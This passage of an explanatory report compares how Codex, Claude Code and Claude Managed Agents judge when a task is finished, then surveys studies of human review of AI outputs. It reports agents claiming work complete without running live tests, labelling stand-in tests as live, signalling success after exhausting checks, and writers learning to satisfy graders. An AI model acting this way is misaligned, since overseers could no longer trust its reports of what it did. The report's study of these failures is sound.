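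| Round | Topics covered | What the grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 7 | No figure for the charges that electricity companies levy on peak demand, and a news article cited for a charging company's losses |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | A press release filed with the American financial regulator, cited where the rubric required an annual or quarterly report |
| 3 | 7 of 7 | Nothing |

The whole run took just under 13 minutes. A grader without the rubric might well have accepted the second draft, whose source was on the regulator's website. Nowicki and Bhat warn that by default a grader tends to approve everything. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover a topic, the grader can pass it after finding any paragraph on that topic. They recommend requiring the grader to produce evidence, such as the figure itself, before it can pass a criterion.

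Even this strict rubric missed some problems. Nowicki and Bhat had told the writer to produce one page, but after the first revision the file had about 8,000 characters, including the sources, which is far more than a page normally holds. The rubric didn't mention length, so the grader had no basis for flagging the excess.

In the third round, the grader also accepted a doubtful citation. The brief gave the charging company's loss as $126.7 million, and the rubric required the quoted passage to support the claim. The quotation was only the heading of a financial table, with two dates and no loss figure, though the table itself may well contain the right one. The grader still reported that all six quotations supported their claims.

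### When the budget runs out

OpenAI treats reaching a budget and finishing the task as separate events. If a user wants a web page to respond within 120 milliseconds and the token budget runs out when it still takes 130, Codex should start no new work, summarise what it has done and suggest the next step. The token budget is optional, so a user who doesn't set one relies on the model's judgement that the task is done, a general usage limit or a manual stop.

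Claude Code users who want a limit on turns have to write it into the condition, for example by adding "or stop after 20 turns". The judge determines from the conversation whether the agent has reached the limit. Read literally, "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is met on the twentieth turn even if tests still fail, and Claude Code records a met condition as achieved, so it helps to read the judge's reason as well as the recorded result.

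In Managed Agents, if the draft still needs revision after the last permitted round, the result is "max_iterations_reached", and the agent gets one closing turn without another evaluation. A low cap on rounds gives a grader that makes random errors fewer chances to pass a bad draft. Nowicki and Bhat set their cap at five because their rubric was strict. When runs keep reaching the cap with the same complaint, they advise users to suspect that the writer can't act on the feedback.

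Both coding agents also have a safeguard against repeated turns that produce only text. Codex doesn't start another automatic turn after one in which it used no tools. Claude Code stops the loop after several such turns in a row but keeps the goal set so that the user can continue.

These safeguards don't prevent all waste. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* reports that, in the consultancy's archive of 3,808 Codex sessions, the 52 that used goal mode consumed half of all input tokens. Relux Works attributes this to agents that were waiting for something else to finish. Codex restarted them almost immediately after each turn, and they reread a very long conversation every time they checked on progress. Some of the difference is probably because people tend to use goal mode for their largest tasks.

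A budget can also be too small. In a preliminary test described in Google's *Measuring What Matters with Jules*, an agent tried to identify the larger engineering problem behind groups of related bugs. On complex problems, one of its top five diagnoses was correct in 33% of cases with two rounds of exploration and 57% with three.

Other software may misread why an agent stopped. In *The agent said it ran the checks*, the developer Sarajčić (2026) recommends a stop hook, a script that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back if they fail. But Codex could use up its allowed checks and still report a completed turn, with the exit code that conventionally means success, so Sarajčić relied on the hook's own record.

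### Claimed gains and reports from users

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) claims that using outcomes raised agents' task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. On the company's internal benchmarks for creating files, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations.

The announcement doesn't include the number of tasks, the models used or who decided what counted as success. If a grader like the one in the loop also marked the final files, some of the gain could come from writers learning to satisfy that grader. It is also unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. From a starting rate of 50%, a rise of 8.4% would mean 54.2% if relative and 58.4% if in percentage points.

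Anthropic also lists customers, including Spiral, a writing product from the media company Every. Spiral scores each draft against a rubric of editorial principles and the user's own voice, and returns only drafts that pass. Another customer, Wisedocs, uses outcomes to check document reviews against its own guidelines and reports that reviews are 50% faster. Spiral's use shows that a company trusts a rubric to judge open-ended writing, but neither example shows that the results are better.

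User reports are useful mainly for the problems they reveal. *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, says that Codex called components complete without running the final live test, and that some tests it labelled live had used stand-ins. This is one person's account, though it resembles the case of the plugin that passed its test and then hung.

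Google says that benchmarks exist for narrowly defined tasks but not for goals that require an agent to work out what matters. A fair comparison of the three mechanisms would give each the same tasks, working model and budget, and use a hidden checker to count false completions. It would also need to count how often each mechanism kept an agent working after the task was done.

### Writing a finish line

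Both companies steer users away from the hardest cases, which are tasks without a clear end state. OpenAI advises against using a Goal when the finish line is vague, and gives "make this better" as an example. Anthropic recommends /goal for work with a verifiable end state. For rubrics, it recommends criteria such as "the CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "the data looks good", because vague criteria produce unreliable grades. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* adds that a clear condition means Claude doesn't have to decide for itself what is good enough.

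*How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used Codex to search well-known software for bugs in a joint project with OpenAI. When a goal asked only for bugs in a particular program, the agent couldn't tell when it was finished and kept reporting faults with no practical importance. When a goal asked for both bugs and thorough coverage of the code, the agent did one much better than the other. Splitting the work into separate goals, each for one part of the program, worked far better.

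A goal could also be too narrow. Codex found nothing when it was given the exact cause of a known bug and told to look for similar ones. It found many when the goal was one sentence about the general type of bug, and Trail of Bits reported nine.

Trail of Bits also asks Codex to draft its own goals, list ways a model could meet them with little work, and revise the criteria to rule those out before the run begins. Codex tended not to read all the code even when prompted to, so the engineers built a tool that records which lines it has read.

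For research tasks, OpenAI suggests a completion criterion that allows for an incomplete answer. In its example, Codex tried to reproduce the results of a paper on financial trading, but the original random seeds and trained models were unavailable. The goal was a report that separated reproduced results, approximations, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty, so Codex could finish without claiming to have reproduced everything. A pool briefing could likewise mark the price of the roof as confirmed and the cost of closure as an estimate.

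OpenAI's advice on written work is less helpful for the briefing. It replaces "write docs for this feature" with a request for a page that covers named topics, builds without errors and lists commands that match the current software. A page can meet all of these conditions and still confuse its readers. Brownell likewise told VentureBeat that these loops work best when the end state can be verified, and that human decisions matter far more on tasks that need design judgement.

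### The pool briefing in each product

Suppose the officer gives all three products the original request for a two-page briefing that lets a councillor decide how to vote. Each produces the draft about the pool's history and other towns' experience.

Codex can measure the length and open all twelve sources, but it can judge whether the draft "lets a councillor decide" only from the draft itself, which it wrote on the assumption that a councillor needs background information. If its audit uses the same assumption, it will find that the draft meets every requirement.

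Claude Code's judge doesn't start with that assumption, but it reads a conversation in which the agent may have explained why the history matters. The judge can't open files, so if the conversation contains only a confident summary of the draft, it can't check the draft for the missing choice. Advani's judges often accepted similarly confident claims from customer service agents. If the conversation includes the whole draft, the judge might notice that the roof and the March deadline are missing, but only if it already has that information or infers that a vote requires options. Even then, it couldn't check a price against the council's accounts.

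The grader in Managed Agents can open the briefing and the accounts if the officer provides them. But it grades against the officer's rubric, so if the rubric covers only length, sources and other towns, the grader would pass the draft in the first round.

The officer could add a criterion that the briefing must give a financial figure for each option. The next draft might say that a new roof costs $900,000 and that closing the pool saves $150,000 a year. The grader could quote both figures as evidence and mark the criterion as met, but the councillor would be comparing a one-time cost with an annual saving. Closing the building may also have costs.

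OpenAI and Anthropic both offer help with unclear requirements. OpenAI's Codex can interview the user before it sets a goal, and Anthropic suggests asking Claude to turn a good earlier example into a rubric. An interview might well reveal the choice between the roof and closure. But the officer may not think to compare the costs over the same ten years until they see the two figures in the draft.

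## Studies of human review of uncertain outputs

The officer notices the mismatched costs only because somebody reads the draft before the councillor does. A council that produces hundreds of documents a week can't read them all closely, so it has to choose which ones a person reviews. Choosing is only worthwhile if the reviewer catches what the system missed.

### Predicting which verdicts are wrong

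Bachar and colleagues faced this choice in content moderation. Their predictor of model errors combines three kinds of signal:

- Token probabilities: how much probability the model gave its verdict, how far that was ahead of the runner-up, and how widely the rest was spread.
- Stated confidence: the number that the model gives with its verdict.
- Declining to decide: the model can answer that the evidence is inconclusive, for example because a video frame is ambiguous, or that the policy doesn't clearly cover the case.

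They trained a simple linear predictor on these signals for nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The test data came from 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. For comparison, they also escalated cases using a cut-off on a single token-probability signal.

For GPT-4o-mini, the predictor cut the reported cost from $132 with the best single signal to $38 on text, and from $37 to $22 on video. For the three open models tested on video, the predictor cost about the same as a single signal.

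These costs come from the formula described earlier, which counts each error twice. The study's F1 scores imply roughly how many errors each rule caught, so the text costs can be recalculated with each error counted once.

| Rule for GPT-4o-mini on text | Cases reviewed | Errors missed, out of 150 | Reported cost | Cost with each error counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
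| Best single signal | 331 | about 33 | $132 | about $207 |
| Predictor | 148 | about 45 | $38 | about $118 |

A review in this study costs 64% as much as an error, so at least 64% of reviews must find an error for reviewing to be worthwhile. Reviews prompted by the predictor found an error about 71% of the time, compared with 35% for those prompted by the single-signal rule. The predictor is clearly better than that rule, but even with perfect reviewers it barely improves on having no review.

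Moderating a post is also easier than judging an essay. A reviewer compares one post with one written policy and answers yes or no, whereas a briefing can be accurate but badly organised and useless to its reader. The two ways of declining to decide may carry over to briefings better than the yes-or-no judgement does. If the pool briefing lacks a quote for the roof, somebody has to get one. If the model can't determine what "lets a councillor decide" requires, it has to ask the officer.

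### Spending reviews where they can change something

The output most likely to be wrong isn't always the best one to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank outputs by

$$\text{Review value} = \frac{r\,c\,h}{q}$$

where $r$ is the chance that the output is wrong, $c$ is how readily a reviewer could correct it, $h$ is the harm it would do and $q$ is the cost of the review.

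Suppose the council has time to review only one of two documents. A note on the pool's history, written for the archive, probably contains a wrong date. The pool briefing is less likely to be wrong, but it goes to a vote tonight.

| | Archive note | Pool briefing, before the vote | Pool briefing, after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a review fixes the error in time | 90% | 50% | 0% |
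| Harm from an error | $10 | $400 | $400 |
| Harm avoided by a review, on average | $5.40 | $40 | $0 |
| Harm avoided per dollar, if a review costs $4 | $1.35 | $10 | $0 |

A queue sorted by the chance of an error would put the archive note first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly recommends placing human checks before an action becomes irreversible.

Park and colleagues use two measures of what a review queue leaves behind. The wrong-answer exposure ratio is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. Post-repair residual exposure also counts a reviewed answer as still exposed if the reviewer couldn't have corrected it from the available evidence:

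$$\text{Residual exposure} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers that are reviewed and repairable}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

One study compared ranking answers for review by risk with ranking them by review value, using 720 artificial answers about company finances and scientific claims, half of them wrong. The budget covered reviewing 20% of the answers, or 144, so at least 60% of the 360 wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. But the risk ranking selected only about 43 errors that a reviewer could repair, compared with 102 for the review-value ranking. Residual exposure, the share of errors that were either unreviewed or not repairable by the reviewer, was therefore 88.1% for risk and 71.6% for review value.

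No people took part in this test. Park and colleagues set the values of $c$ by hand, from 1.00 for a wrong number down to 0.09 for a claim that goes beyond its evidence. When they raised the two scores behind $c$ by 0.2 each, the advantage disappeared.

At the 20% budget, the ranking sent nearly all the wrong numbers to review but none of the overstated claims, and it left more serious errors in circulation than the risk ranking did. The missing choice in the pool briefing is harder to repair than a wrong number, so a queue like this might never send the briefing to a reviewer. To avoid that, the council would have to measure what its reviewers can repair.

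### Unsure, or sure that it needs a specialist

A system can escalate a case because it hasn't reached a verdict or because its verdict is that the case needs an expert. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, built a system in which both reasons lead to the same result. Three model-based checkers examine a text in turn, and each labels it safe, unsafe or "escalate". The system samples each checker's verdict repeatedly until one label is clearly ahead. If the sampling budget runs out first, the system also escalates the text. A text that all three checkers escalate goes to a clinician.

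Karnam and Joshi's system sent all 161 texts in one dataset to a clinician when each checker had a budget of 50 samples, which was too few to put any label clearly ahead. With 100 samples per checker, it sent only 3.7% of the same texts, so nearly all of the first escalations were due to the smaller budget. A clinician would have learned nothing about the patients from them. The system doesn't record whether the budget or the text caused an escalation, and Karnam and Joshi leave that to future work.

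The distinction determines who should receive a briefing. If a judge gives inconsistent answers about whether the draft treats closure fairly, more samples, a stronger model or a careful colleague might settle the question. If it consistently flags the paragraph on redundancies as needing an employment lawyer, more samples would waste money, and the colleague would have to pass the draft to a lawyer.

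### How many errors reviewers catch

A human review adds little if the reviewer accepts whatever the system wrote. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer to each question with its sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

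According to the published counts, the system's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician reviewing it ended with the right answer in 31 of those (34%). The system alone was right 87.5% of the time, and the physicians using it did worse on the same questions.

Wrong answers were more persuasive when sources seemed to support them. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the support at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, the first draft of the pool briefing had a dozen real sources that supported its text, which could have reassured a reviewer in the same way.

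Explanations don't reliably stop people from relying on wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites evidence that even incorrect explanations make people rely more on AI advice. But in five experiments that Jarmak reviews, people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. An explanation that points to the line in the accounts that gives the roof's price is probably more useful than a paragraph on why the price is reasonable.

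Jarmak also describes a 2021 experiment with 199 people on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them answer first. It reduced over-reliance where explanations had not, but participants rated the most effective versions least favourably. Answering first doesn't fully prevent over-reliance, since many of Chanda and colleagues' physicians did so and still gave up right answers. In a 2024 study of pathologists that Jarmak cites, time pressure made errors from over-reliance more severe but no more frequent.

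*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists did harm by adopting wrong AI advice in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. The comparable figure in the dermatology study was 17 of 736, or 2.3%. Both figures depend on how often the AI was wrong, so the difference doesn't by itself show that the pathologists were more careful.

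The amount of checking also affects how many errors AI reviewers catch. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked drafts against companies' financial statements and could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although 30% did, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Human reviewers might also check less after a long run of good briefings, but this experiment didn't include human reviewers.

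### What people notice that models miss

The best evidence that human reviewers add something different comes from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), which compares human and AI comments on the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Something missing was the subject of 24.6% of the human comments and 5.4% of the AI comments, while the AI reviewers commented far more on formatting. In 109 of 139 AI-written files that both had reviewed, a person raised a concern that the AI had missed.

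The difference may be because people and AI systems were looking for different things. The researchers therefore gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full project, and counted how many of 1,912 human concerns each reviewer also raised. The best raised 3.9% and the worst 1.3%. The scoring was strict, since a comment counted only if it made the same point in the same direction. These percentages don't count valid problems that the AI reviewers found and the people missed.

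Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the other seven cases, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Seven errors are too few for a general rule, and no people reviewed the papers for comparison. But the pool briefing's main fault is also an omission, so human review might be most useful there.

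That benefit depends on whether the person does the checking themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature journals, including reviews by AI systems. One scientist reported using Claude Code to check an AI reviewer's point, and another thought a point seemed correct without having read all the code. A council that records such verdicts as human approval would overestimate how much its staff had checked.

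### What "correct" means when experts disagree

Even experts disagree about open-ended answers. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with one another on 77% of scores for one set of clinical cases and 88% for another. Claude's scores agreed with the physicians' on 82% and 91%, respectively. No standard model matched the physicians' agreement on all five tasks, and the models gave different scores to the same answers under the same rubric.

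A model that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other isn't necessarily a better judge than they are. Suppose that 87% of officers would give the same verdict on each briefing, and the other 13% the opposite. Two officers chosen at random would then agree with probability

$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$$

A judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with an individual officer 87% of the time. Its score would be higher because it never takes the minority view, even when the minority has noticed something important.

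How much experts disagree also depends on what they are asked to judge. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated AI-written accounts of 20 court judgments. Their ratings matched in 64.3% of cases for how general an issue was and in every case for the outcome. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes high agreement easier. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers marked separate legal issues within each answer, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.87 out of 1. Splitting up an answer can therefore make verdicts more consistent, but it does not make them more complete.

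When experts disagree, an accuracy figure should come with a definition of "correct". The roof price can count as correct if it matches the contractor's quote. The wording might count as fair if most councillors from both sides accept it, and reporting a split vote may be more accurate than reporting a single verdict. The officer's answer counts for more than a majority of outside experts on whether the briefing says what the officer wanted.

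A reference label can also be wrong. Karnam and Joshi found that their system missed the same 5 of 50 high-risk posts under every setting that produced verdicts. They had labelled each post according to the forum it appeared in. On reading the five missed posts, they found that two explicitly denied any suicidal intent and one came from a carer asking how to help somebody else. The system's verdicts on some of these posts may have been reasonable, though the denials are less clear because a clinician might still recognise a risk.

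### Agents that ask the person who made the request

A reviewer can find a wrong price, an unsupported claim or a confusing paragraph. But an accountant who reviews the pool briefing doesn't know whether the officer wanted a recommendation or only the two options. One question to the officer could settle this, whereas more reviewers would also have to guess.

Usage data show that agents do stop to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons it stopped were:

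| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About half of Claude's stops concerned what the user wanted, either to offer a choice or to clarify a request. Anthropic acknowledges that the data don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). A question from Claude might have made some of those interruptions unnecessary.

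A coding agent can ask fewer questions about the vaguest requests than about somewhat clearer ones. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on instructions for managing computer systems that left out varying amounts of the user's intent. Claude Haiku in Claude Code asked the user a question in 30% of runs when the intent was clearest, 63% at the second-vaguest level, and 50% at the vaguest. When agents stopped without acting, they almost always either asked a question or silently left the task undone, rather than refusing outright.

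How often a model asked questions also depended on the software around it. One OpenAI model asked questions roughly three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode, another coding tool, possibly because Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without changing the model.

*Asking What Matters* found that asking more questions doesn't necessarily help with software tasks. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves what to ask. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does, and uses each reply to choose the next question or stop asking. On a benchmark of coding requests, the method identified the necessary questions more accurately than the comparison methods for all four agents tested.

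The same test could work for the pool briefing. The officer's answer about what the councillor has to choose between would change most of the two pages, while an answer about whether to use headings would change little. If the officer has gone home for the day, the agent could put the question about the councillor's options at the top of the draft, so that whoever opens it in the morning sees it is still unanswered.
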